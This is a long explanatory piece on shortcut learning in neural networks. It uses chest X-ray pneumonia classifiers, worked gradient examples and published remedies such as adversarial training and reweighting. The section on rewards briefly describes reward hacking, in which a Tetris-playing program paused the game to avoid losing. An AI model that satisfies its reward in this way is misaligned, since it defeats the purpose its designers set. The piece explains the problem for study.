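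### When the lung sign would be enough

If the lung sign is always right, an ideal predictor does not need the mark, but a model trained step by step can still learn to use it.

Take a logistic regression, the simplest relative of a neural network, with one weight for each of two inputs. The lung input is +1 on every film with pneumonia and −1 on every other film. The mark is +3 or −3, and its sign is right on 95% of films. Its larger values represent a more conspicuous cue. With the label *y* coded as +1 or −1, the loss on a film is

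L = log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w₁ · lung + w₂ · mark)

This is the unweighted form of CheXNet's cross-entropy. The film's margin, *m*, is positive when the model classifies the film correctly, and it grows with the model's confidence.

Each training step moves a weight in proportion to the average, over all films, of *y* times the input times the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong answer. Both weights start at zero, so that probability is 0.5 for every film, and the first gradients (with the sign that lowers the loss) are:

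- lung: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50
- mark: 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

Training increases the weight on the less reliable cue faster than the weight on the more reliable one. The less reliable cue's input is also three times as large, so its effect on the score grows about eight times as fast.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the lung weight is 0.05 and the mark's weight is 0.135 after one step. The model now classifies 95% of the films correctly and gets every exception wrong. The mark's weight peaks at 0.8 by about step 45. By then the model gives the correct label a probability of about 95% on the ordinary films, so they contribute little to the gradient, and the push on the lung weight has fallen from 0.50 to less than 0.09. Half of that push comes from the exceptions. They drive the lung weight up and the mark's weight down until, at about step 230, the lung input outweighs the mark and the model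 classifies every film correctly.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked out where this process ends for linear models on data that some linear rule classifies perfectly. The loss on such data never reaches a minimum, because larger weights always make the model more confident and the loss smaller. The weights therefore grow without limit, but the ratios between them converge to those of the minimum-norm solution, also called the maximum-margin solution. This is the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every film a margin of at least 1.

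In the example, the ordinary films require w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and the exceptions require w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so a classifier trained for long enough stops relying on the mark.

However, the mark's relative contribution fades very slowly. Its weight here settles near 0.49 while the lung weight grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the lung weight takes roughly 400,000 steps to reach twenty times the mark's. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same kind of set-up and proved that the mark's relative contribution fades only as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time. It fades more slowly when the mark is more reliable.

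Stopping training early therefore preserves the shortcut, and a run that ends at step 200 still misclassifies every exception. Engineers often stop when the loss on held-out films starts to rise, to prevent overfitting. In this small model that loss keeps falling, so this stopping rule would not end training too soon, but a network with millions of parameters can start to overfit before the slower cue has caught up.

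If the mark is right on every training film, the model never stops relying on it. Every film then imposes the same condition, w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that meet it are 0.1 for the lung sign and 0.3 for the mark. The mark therefore supplies 0.9 of the margin of 1. If both weights start at zero, they stay in this 1:3 ratio throughout training. On a film from elsewhere with a misleading mark, the margin is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the model gets the film wrong even though the lung sign is perfectly reliable. More training on the archive cannot correct this, because none of its films has a misleading mark.

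Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, added an easy cue to real photographs. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and changed one pixel in every training picture. Each class had its own pixel position and colour, chosen to stand out as consistently as possible. On unaltered test pictures, the accuracy of DenseNet-121, the design behind CheXNet, fell from 94.1% to 11.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The accuracy of ResNet-18, another common design, fell from 94.0% to 15.6%.

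A ResNet-18 already trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures still learned the shortcut when Wu and colleagues continued its training on the altered ones. CheXNet also started from a network trained on photographs, and this result gives little reason to expect that the earlier training would keep CheXNet from learning hospital marks.

### What makes a cue easy

In the worked example, the mark was easy to learn because its numbers were larger. Geirhos and colleagues describe the general idea as the "Principle of Least Effort", a linguistics term for how speakers save effort, such as by shortening "airplane" to "plane". They argue that the architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser together determine what is easy for a network to learn. Their network that told stars from moons by position had three fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each location in the image. They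 note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, would have prevented this shortcut.

The principle that training favours the easier cue is close to circular by itself, because one can call whatever cue a network learned the easier one. Testing the principle requires a measure of ease that does not depend on what the network learned.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find rules with simple boundaries between the classes. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the shape of that boundary. A cue is simplest if a single cut separates positive from negative examples. If they alternate in seven bands, the boundary needs six cuts.

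In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, a simple cue was right 95% of the time, and each of many seven-band cues was right 100% of the time. An ideal predictor would ignore the simple cue, but the trained networks scored only about 95% on new data. When the researchers scrambled the simple cue, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the others. When they removed the simple cue before training, the same kinds of network learned the seven-band cues and scored 100%. The networks therefore had enough capacity and data to learn the better rule, but they did not learn it when the simple cue was present, even when the researchers tried different learning rates and other training settings.

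The same pattern appeared in images. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four standard networks, including DenseNet-121, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random did not affect their accuracy, although one of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on photographs alone. Neither averaging several networks nor adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples, removed this reliance on the digit.

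Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, still describe it as a central shortcoming of image classifiers.

Boundary shape is only one of the things that can make a cue easy to learn. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a cue predicts the label (predictivity) from how easily a network can extract it (availability). They also separate the statistical explanation from the optimisation one more cleanly than most, by calculating how much an ideal classifier would rely on the shortcut and counting only the reliance beyond that.

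Experiments on artificial data used a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so at most 90% of the time. Multiplying the shortcut's values made it more available to the network. When the multiplier was large enough, networks relied more on the shortcut than on the core feature, even when the shortcut was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and nearly absent in purely linear models.

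That last result seems to conflict with the worked example, in which a linear model favoured the larger input. The likely reason is that the classes overlap in Hermann's data, so no rule is perfect and the loss has a minimum at finite weights. At that minimum, a linear model makes the same predictions whatever the scale of an input, because a smaller weight cancels out larger values. When a perfect rule exists, as in the worked example, the loss has no such minimum, and the scale affects both the path of training and the solution it approaches.

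Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colours predicted the label. They varied availability by changing the shapes' sizes. ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. They also used Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which the background, water or land, tends to match the type of bird. The networks depended on the background more than an ideal classifier would. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds whose background did not match their type.

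None of these experiments used X-rays, but they suggest why a network learns hospital cues so readily. A small consolidation covers a few percent of a film, whereas the brightness and texture that identify the hospital extend over the whole image. But the single-pixel experiment shows that even a tiny cue can dominate if it is extreme and perfectly reliable.

### Why the harder cue may never catch up

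Simplicity and availability help explain which cue a network learns first, but not why it fails to learn the better cue later. The worked example shows one reason. Once the mark had made the model confident about most films, those films contributed almost nothing to the gradient, so the lung weight grew slowly.

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their account, the most frequent features deprive the rarer ones of gradient. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about the effect in *Gradient Starvation*, using a linear approximation of a very wide network and assigning each feature a strength. When two features overlap in the training examples, increasing the strength of the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

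They illustrate the problem with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network can reach zero loss by learning to follow the arrows, and after that the loss provides no training signal for learning chess. In their view, learning the arrows is harmless in itself, but it becomes a problem when the network does not go on to learn chess.

Spectral decoupling, a proposed remedy, adds a penalty on the square of the network's output score. The penalty limits how confident the network can become through one feature, so the other features keep receiving gradient. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, the network had to tell low digits from high ones. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, and the penalty raised it to 68.4%.

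This result is weaker evidence for gradient starvation than it looks. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicted it about 85% of the time on average (log-odds of 1.10 and 1.73). As in the first worked example, an ideal predictor of the training labels would have followed colour whenever the two conflicted, so ordinary training failed here largely for statistical reasons. Pezeshki and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned every method on the test condition, which is impossible for a hospital that has not yet supplied data.

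Their experiment with CelebA, in which a classifier tells blond hair from dark in celebrity photographs, is more relevant. Hair colour is visible, but gender is a strong shortcut because blond men make up only 0.85% of the training pictures. A classifier trained in the ordinary way was right on 94.6% of all pictures but on 40.4% of those of blond men, the worst group. With the penalty, worst-group accuracy rose to 83.2%. But the baseline depends heavily on tuning. With ordinary training on the same task, Puli and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 72.8% when they used that measure to choose the learning rate and other settings, and 57.5% when they chose them without knowing the groups.

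Puli and colleagues explain differently why a model relies on the worse cue. In the two-weight example, long training eventually ends the model's reliance on the mark because only the lung input can correct the examples the mark gets wrong. A real image contains many other features that can correct them. Their test case had 1,000 training examples, a feature that was always right, a mark that was ten times as large but right only 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The trained linear model classified every training example correctly. On new data in which the mark was usually wrong, its accuracy stayed below 40%, and it was no better than chance even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

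The model used the mark for the ordinary examples and memorised the exceptions through their noise. On new data it was right about 90% of the time when the mark agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. The noise makes memorisation possible because a pattern of weights that matches the exceptions raises their margins in proportion to the number of noise inputs, but disturbs other examples only in proportion to its square root. Puli and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution relies more on the mark than on the perfect feature if there are enough noise inputs, the mark is large enough and the exceptions are few enough. Training for longer only brings the model closer to that solution. The result holds even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

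Nagarajan and colleagues found a related effect that does not need pure noise. On handwritten digits, the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin grow as the training set grows, possibly because larger sets contain harder examples. Small weights are therefore enough to fit a few exceptions. The solution with the smallest weights overall uses the mark for the many ordinary examples and puts modest weights on the real features to fit the exceptions.

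Another experiment isolated the effect of slow training in neural networks. Every picture appeared in the dataset twice, once with a mark that matched the label and once with a mark that did not. The matching versions were then copied until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copies add no new pictures, so they do not change the minimum-norm solution of a linear model. Networks trained on the lopsided set still relied more on the mark, which suggests that training itself was the cause.

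A rule based only on a perfect feature gives every example the same margin, while a rule based on the mark gives ordinary examples larger margins than exceptions. If the margin account is right, penalising very large margins should make a model rely less on the mark. Puli and colleagues tried four losses that do this. Worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA, though the CelebA baseline varied widely between the two runs.

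One of the four losses is spectral decoupling, so its success is not evidence for the margin account over gradient starvation. Puli and colleagues argue that their margin account is more general, because the penalty also works in their noise experiment, where an assumption of the gradient-starvation theory fails. They also object that simplicity bias cannot explain a preference between two equally simple linear cues. These points show that neither gradient starvation nor simplicity bias covers every case, but all three mechanisms could operate in the same network. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism accounts for every failure, even in very simple tasks.

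The underlying mathematics has held up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, also describes the weights continuing to grow late in training while their direction slowly turns towards the maximum-margin solution. How far these results apply to pneumonia detection remains uncertain, because the guarantees of Puli and colleagues assume a feature that fully determines the label, and a chest film often contains no such feature.

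### Why more films of the same kind do not help

More data usually reduces overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples. Adding films from the same population does not remove a shortcut, because the cue really is associated with pneumonia in that population.

| | Overfitted rule | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Training films | Works | Works |
| New films from the same hospitals | Fails | Works |
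| Films on which the cue no longer tracks the disease | Fails | Fails |
| Effect of more films of the same kind | Usually improves it | Leaves it in place |

In the first worked example, a larger archive only makes the estimates of 1.39 and 2.94 more precise. In the second, ten times as many films with the same 95% agreement leave the first gradients at 0.50 and 1.35. Geirhos and colleagues likewise note that systematic biases persist even in very large datasets.

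The number of exceptions grows with the archive, which can make them harder to memorise. Puli's theorem requires the noise inputs to outnumber the exceptions by a sufficient factor, so a model of fixed size could fail to meet that condition if the archive were large enough. A mark that adds information would still have a statistical advantage, and the model would still be slow to start learning a less conspicuous lung sign.

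Delzer and Bender note that validation data usually share the spurious correlation, so a model that relies on it still scores well when engineers choose between versions. The few training films that don't fit the correlation do not prevent the shortcut, because they are easy to overfit. A network can therefore use the shortcut for most training films and memorise the answers for the rest.

Changing the mix of training data can help even when adding more of the same data does not. If the mark agrees with the label only half of the time, its log-odds weight in the first example and its first gradient in the second are both zero. Equalising pneumonia rates across hospitals works in this way. Giving the exceptions more weight in the loss is less dependable because, as Puli and colleagues point out, reweighting leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged when a perfect rule exists. Discarding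 ordinary films does change that solution, but the smaller training set is easier to overfit.

### From fixed labels to rewards

Geirhos and colleagues extend the idea of a shortcut to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Their example is a program that was meant to play Tetris but instead paused the game to avoid losing. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfies the reward function as written but not its purpose.

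Training scores a model's output, not the reason for it. An agent rewarded for not losing gets the same reward whether it plays well or pauses the game, and cross-entropy loss depends on the probability assigned to the correct label, not on the image features used to produce it. If an unintended way to score well is easier to find than the intended one, training can settle on it, and a good score under the same conditions will not reveal this.

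The closest parallel is a robot trained in simulation, which may rely on details of the simulator and fail in the real world, much as a classifier that relies on the hospital mark can fail at a new hospital. Geirhos and colleagues report that varying the colours, sizes, textures and lighting in the simulation helps a lot. Like balancing the hospitals, this makes the unwanted cue less reliable during training.

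Unlike an agent, a pneumonia classifier learns from a fixed archive, and its predictions change neither the films nor their labels. An agent's actions affect what happens next and therefore what it learns from. It can reach situations its designers never considered, such as a permanently paused game, whereas a classifier can only exploit associations already in its archive. The calculations above also do not transfer directly to agents, because they assume fixed examples with known right answers.

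The two failures also differ in whether the target itself is faulty. When a classifier relies on a hospital mark, the labels may be perfectly correct, and testing on correctly labelled images from another hospital will reveal the error. The Tetris program earned its reward by the rule it was given and would do so in any new game scored the same way, so only a separate measure, such as the number of lines cleared, would reveal the problem. The pneumonia counterpart of a faulty reward is a faulty label, such as those caused by text-mining errors in the NIH archive.

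## X-ray projection and patient sex: training a model to ignore a named cue

Balancing an archive weakens a shortcut by changing what the cue predicts. Another approach keeps the same films but changes the training objective, so that the loss rises whenever the network's output depends on a cue researchers have named in advance. The main experiments on chest X-rays have used the projection of the film and the sex of the patient as cues.

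### Projection in the Stanford films

The detector is against the patient's chest for a PA film and behind the back for a bedside AP film. The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so on an AP film it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Janizek and colleagues passed 10,000 Stanford films through a DenseNet-121 trained only on everyday photographs, and its outputs for AP and PA films already differed clearly. When trained to tell the two projections apart, the same architecture reached an AUC of 1.0.

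AP films usually show more disease because patients who need a bedside film tend to be sicker. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, an analysis of 112,104 films from ChestX-ray14, the odds of a consolidation label were more than three times as high on AP films as on PA films, after adjustment for age and sex. In Stanford's CheXpert, which Janizek and colleagues used for training, the pneumonia label is instead less common on AP films (2.1%) than on PA films (3.9%).

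They do not explain the reversal. The label was meant for films in which infection appeared to be the primary diagnosis, and radiologists may hesitate to suggest infection when a bedridden patient's white patches could have several other causes. Whatever the reason, a network that learns from these Stanford films to give PA films higher scores has learned a pattern that probably does not hold at many other hospitals.

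### Reading the projection from the pneumonia score

To test whether a classifier uses the projection rather than merely recognising it, Janizek and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier and froze it. They then trained a second, much smaller network to predict the projection from the single score the classifier gave each film. If the scores have the same distribution on AP and PA films, the second network can do no better than chance. If it does better, the pneumonia score depends on the projection.

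They ran this test for projection and for sex. A network can identify either one almost perfectly from the whole image (the AUC for sex was 0.9997). The second network could predict the projection from the pneumonia score alone, but not the sex. This makes sense, because 2.39% of the men's films and 2.42% of the women's films had the pneumonia label, so knowing the sex would hardly have lowered the classifier's loss.

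Some dependence on projection is legitimate. Even a perfect pneumonia detector would score PA films slightly higher on average, because a larger share of them are labeled as pneumonia. But at Stanford's rates, the AUC for guessing the projection from a perfect detector's output would be only 0.51, whereas Janizek and colleagues report 0.76 for data with a two-to-one ratio between the projections.

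They also built training sets of 10,000 AP and 10,000 PA films, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varying how the positive films were split between the two projections. When the rates were equal, the score did not distinguish AP from PA films (AUC 0.50), even though the two kinds of film still looked different and came from different kinds of patient. When pneumonia was ten times as common on PA films, the AUC was 0.92, and at a hundred times it was 0.94.

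The more unequal the rates, the worse the classifiers did on films from another hospital. Their AUC for pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset, was 0.651 with equal rates, 0.624 at two to one, 0.585 at ten to one and 0.575 at a hundred to one. Part of this fall may have another cause, as with the engineered hospital cohorts of Zech and colleagues. At a hundred to one, only 10 of the 1,000 positive films were AP films, so the network was trained on almost no examples of pneumonia in that projection.

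Researchers still use projection as a test cue. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes ten training sets built to link projection more and more strongly to effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. In the set with the weakest link, 9.9% of AP films and 17.9% of PA films show an effusion. In the set with the strongest link, the figures are 0.6% and 81.0%.

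### Training against an adversary

Janizek and colleagues then made the second network part of the training. In this role it is called an adversary, because the classifier's loss goes down when the adversary's predictions get worse. For a film *x* with pneumonia label *y*, pneumonia score *s* and projection *v*, the classifier's loss is

L = −log p(y | x) + λ · log p(v | s)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. In the second, p(v | s) is the probability that the adversary, given the score s, assigns to the film's true projection, and λ is the strength of the penalty, set to 1 here. If the adversary assigns the true projection a probability of 0.9, the second term is −0.11. If it assigns 0.5, the term is −0.69, and the classifier's loss is 0.58 lower than in the first case.

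Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way on all 13 CheXpert labels.
2. Freeze it, and train the adversary to predict the projection from the pneumonia score.
3. Keep the classifier frozen and train the adversary for another full pass through the data.
4. Freeze the adversary and adjust the classifier on a single batch of films to reduce L.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the adversary can only guess and the classifier has stopped improving.

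The adversary trains for a full pass for every batch the classifier trains on, because the penalty is only meaningful if the adversary is up to date. Otherwise the classifier could lower its loss by swapping its scores, giving high ones to AP films instead of PA films, so that an outdated adversary would be confidently wrong. A retrained adversary would predict the projection from the swapped scores just as easily, so the only lasting way to reduce the second term is to make the scores on AP and PA films hard to tell apart.

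In the causal graph, the penalty is meant to block the path through the projection and leave the path through the lungs open. It applies only to the pneumonia score, so the outputs for the other 12 labels can still depend on the projection. The method uses no films from the hospital where the model will be deployed.

### Results in Boston

Janizek and colleagues compared the adversarial model with a standard one and with three older remedies. They trained every model three times on Stanford films and tested it on films from other Stanford patients (internal) and from Boston (external). The same software had labelled both datasets, which removes one common reason for a drop in performance.

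| Method | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial training | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| Projection supplied as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting films to equalise the rates | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Weighting films to equalise the rates | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The standard model's AUC fell by 0.088 from Stanford to Boston, while the adversarial model's fell by only 0.008. At Stanford, however, the adversarial model's AUC was 0.044 lower than the standard model's. A hospital that planned to use the model only on its own patients and did not expect its X-ray practice to change would do better with the standard one.

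Some drop in the internal AUC is expected, because the projection carries a little information about the label at Stanford. A rule that used only the projection would have an AUC of about 0.55 there, and an independent cue that weak should add less than 0.01 to the AUC of a model already at 0.747. The adversary may therefore have removed some useful information about the lungs as well. The internal figures are also imprecise, because the Stanford test set had only 100 films with pneumonia.

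There is a reasonable but incomplete case that the external gain came from ignoring the projection. An adversary trained on the patient's age did not help in Boston (0.695, against 0.703 for standard training), so adversarial training does not seem to improve generalisation for every cue. Janizek and colleagues had not expected a gain from using age, because they doubted that its link to pneumonia would change much between hospitals. However, the Boston dataset did not record the projection at the time, so they could not check whether the projection's link to pneumonia was different there.

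The older remedies did surprisingly badly. Deletion removed 77,117 AP films, more than a third of the training set, which could explain its low scores. Weighting keeps every film but changes how often training draws it. At Stanford's rates, it draws positive PA films about 0.6 times as often as before and positive AP films about 1.1 times as often. Such mild weights should not lower the AUC by 0.1, and weighting did much better in later experiments, so the poor result here may reflect this implementation more than the method.

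### Sex, age and other attributes

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues first measured how well networks could recognise patients' attributes in three datasets: the public MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and a smaller one of 1,296 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The AUC for sex was 1.00 in both public datasets and 0.96 in the small one. For age over about 60, it was 0.95 in CheXpert, 0.90 in MIMIC-CXR and 0.72 in the small dataset. The small dataset also recorded obesity and pacemakers, which the networks recognised with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.97.

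A network can predict an attribute that isn't itself visible in an X-ray by detecting something correlated with it. One network predicted from Boston films which patients had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes, with an AUC of 0.70. Jabbour and colleagues got the same AUC from the patients' ages alone, so the network may have been estimating age.

Race was hard to predict in the small dataset (AUC 0.66, 95% interval 0.54 to 0.79), but only 9% of those patients were Black. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* used larger datasets and reported AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 for predicting race from chest films within groups of similar body-mass index. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55.

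Jabbour and colleagues then turned the attributes into shortcuts. They selected training films so that an attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly, and test films in which the two were unrelated. For comparison, they trained other networks on sets of similar size without the skew. When sex was the cue for pneumonia, the skew lowered the test AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.82 to 0.63 in CheXpert. Real archives are rarely as skewed as these training sets.

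Selecting films also changes which patients the network sees. To avoid this, the researchers kept the same films and blurred them slightly, using one strength of blur for patients with heart failure and another for patients without. They started with a network already trained on the two public datasets. When the difference in blur was hard to detect (an AUC of 0.73), the network diagnosed heart failure with an AUC of 0.83 on test films whose blur was unrelated to diagnosis, about the same as the 0.82 from training without skew. When the difference was easy to detect (an AUC of 0.98), the AUC for diagnosing heart failure fell to 0.59. Both differences in blur matched the diagnosis perfectly during training, so the result supports the idea that training favours cues that are easy to extract.

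### Borrowing features from another disease

As a remedy, Jabbour and colleagues tried transfer learning, which applies what a network has learned from one task to another. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in patients for whom the attribute and pneumonia were unrelated. They then froze everything except the last layer, which has about a thousand weights, and trained that layer to detect heart failure on the skewed films. The last layer can only recombine features that were useful for detecting pneumonia, such as signs of fluid in the lungs. If none of those features represents the patient's age, the layer cannot learn to use age, even if age closely matches the diagnosis.

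With age as the shortcut, the AUC for heart failure rose from 0.66 under ordinary training to 0.84. With sex, it rose from 0.59 to 0.73. These figures are rough because the test set had only 111 patients. The comparison also mixes the effect of freezing with that of pretraining, because the frozen network was pretrained on chest films from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the ordinary one only on photographs. Pretraining on those films without freezing any of the network gave an AUC of 0.71 for both attributes, so nearly all of the improvement for sex came from the additional chest films.

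The frozen features also contained information about the patient's sex. The heart-failure score still predicted it with an AUC of 0.84, down from 0.92. Training a network on pneumonia doesn't push its features to encode sex when the two are unrelated, but it doesn't remove the information about sex that they already contain.

The remedy also needs a second disease that shares visible signs with the first and whose labels do not have the same skew. When Jabbour and colleagues linked the blur to pneumonia as well, the benefit shrank, and when the link was strong, it almost disappeared for the easier cues. Protecting a pneumonia classifier this way would require finding a suitable disease to start from.

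### Weighting the films and matching the sexes

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) adapted the experiment on sex and pneumonia to use a less extreme skew. They took CheXpert films that showed either pneumonia or no abnormality and discarded most of the films of women without pneumonia. In the remaining films, 90% of the women had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men and 30% overall.

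Their method has two parts. The first gives each film a weight that undoes the skew:

u(y, v) = P(y) · P(v) / P(y, v)

Here *y* is the diagnosis and *v* is the sex. The numerator is how common the combination would be if sex and pneumonia were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. The rates above imply that a quarter of the films show women, which gives these weights:

| Group | Share of films | Weight | Share after weighting |
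|---|---|---|---|
| Women with pneumonia | 22.5% | 0.33 | 7.5% |
| Women without pneumonia | 2.5% | 7.00 | 17.5% |
| Men with pneumonia | 7.5% | 3.00 | 22.5% |
| Men without pneumonia | 67.5% | 0.78 | 52.5% |

After weighting, 30% of each sex has pneumonia, so sex no longer predicts the label. This would be enough with unlimited data, but otherwise the result depends heavily on a few films, because each healthy woman counts 21 times as much as a woman with pneumonia.

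The second part is a penalty on differences between the sexes in the network's representation, the list of numbers from which its last layer computes the score. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a similarity that is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average similarity between two women + average similarity between two men − 2 × average similarity between a woman and a man

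If the representations of women and men have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 between two people of the same sex and 0.2 between a woman and a man, the result is 0.8. Training minimises the weighted cross-entropy plus a multiple of this quantity, also computed with the weights.

The penalty needs the weights because most of the women in the skewed films have pneumonia and most of the men do not, so even a network that used only the lungs would represent the two sexes differently. An unweighted penalty would therefore discourage the network from detecting the disease. The adversarial training of Janizek and colleagues has the same flaw in principle, but it should matter much less there because pneumonia rates of 2.1% and 3.9% justify only a small difference in scores.

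Makar and colleagues tested each model on films with the same skew as in training and on films in which half the patients of each sex had pneumonia.

| Training | AUC, same skew | AUC, skew removed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The combined method did best once the skew was gone, but the standard model is a weak baseline. A rule that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.86 on the skewed test films, so a well-trained network that exploited the shortcut should have scored at least that. The standard model scored 0.71, and its results varied widely between runs. Weighting alone is a more informative baseline, and adding the penalty to it raised the score by 0.06.

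The combined model was probably still using sex to some extent, because its AUC fell by 0.10 when the skew disappeared. A score that depends only on the disease would have the same AUC whatever the mix of women and men among the sick and the healthy. The AUC fell by 0.17 with weights alone and by 0.05 with the penalty alone, though the penalty-only model was less accurate.

### A benchmark of the remedies

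These experiments used different cues, skews and baselines, so their remedies are hard to compare. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several remedies on the same films. They used CheXpert with pleural effusion as the disease, so the results may not carry over exactly to pneumonia. In 95% of the training films, the patient was either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. They tested on three sets: the original test films, one where sex and effusion were unrelated, and one where the training pattern was reversed.

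Feature disentanglement means encoding the disease and the cue in separate parts of the network's representation. Müller and Berens reduced each film to four numbers, used two to predict effusion and two to predict sex, and penalised any statistical dependence between the pairs. One penalty was the distance correlation, which is zero only if the pairs are independent. Another used an extra network to estimate their mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one pair from the other. The last column of the table shows how often the patient's sex could be predicted correctly from the two effusion numbers; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

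| Training | AUC, original | AUC, unrelated | AUC, inverted | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Rebalancing, which repeats films from the rare combinations, did almost as well as anything else. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC on the inverted films by only 0.01, far less than the variation between runs, but it removed much more information about sex from the effusion numbers. That could matter if someone later reused them for another task. The mutual-information penalty worked without rebalancing but took 52 minutes to train, compared with 2 minutes for rebalancing alone and 3 for rebalancing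 with distance correlation.

Müller and Berens also tried an MMD penalty, which did badly (0.49 on the inverted films). This does not count against Makar's method, which compared women with men. Müller and Berens instead compared the effusion numbers with the sex numbers. Their penalty did not measure whether the two sets depended on each other, because sets of numbers can have identical distributions and still be completely dependent.

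Rebalancing is the obvious first step when the cue is known and there are enough films of every combination. The evidence for adding the extra penalty is mixed, since it helped in Makar's experiment but barely changed the AUC in this one. The adversary was much less effective here than rebalancing, the reverse of what Janizek and colleagues found. However, unlike theirs, this adversary worked on the network's internal representation, and the skew was far stronger here.

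### Demographic cues at new hospitals

All the experiments on sex used artificial skews and tested on films from the same archive as the training films. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied naturally occurring skews and what happens when a model is used on data from another source. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other datasets. The tasks were to detect effusion, an enlarged heart, collapsed lung and "no finding", but not pneumonia.

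They measured fairness by comparing how often models missed disease in different groups of patients. The more strongly a model's representation encoded age, sex or race, the larger these gaps tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82 for age in the "no finding" task. Several remedies, including adversarial training, nearly closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC. But in the "no finding" task, models with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, so their predicted probabilities were less reliable for some groups than for others.

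The gains in fairness often did not carry over to other hospitals. A model with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at the other hospitals, and in 3 more the relationship was only weakly positive. An earlier version of the work, *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, questioned whether removing such shortcuts was beneficial at all.

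The later study found, more encouragingly, that choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals than choosing the model that looked fairest in Boston. Of the training methods, adversarial removal of demographic information produced the smallest gaps on average. A model can have equal error rates at one hospital because it adjusts for group in a way that happens to suit the patients there. A model with less information about the group is less able to make adjustments that fail elsewhere.

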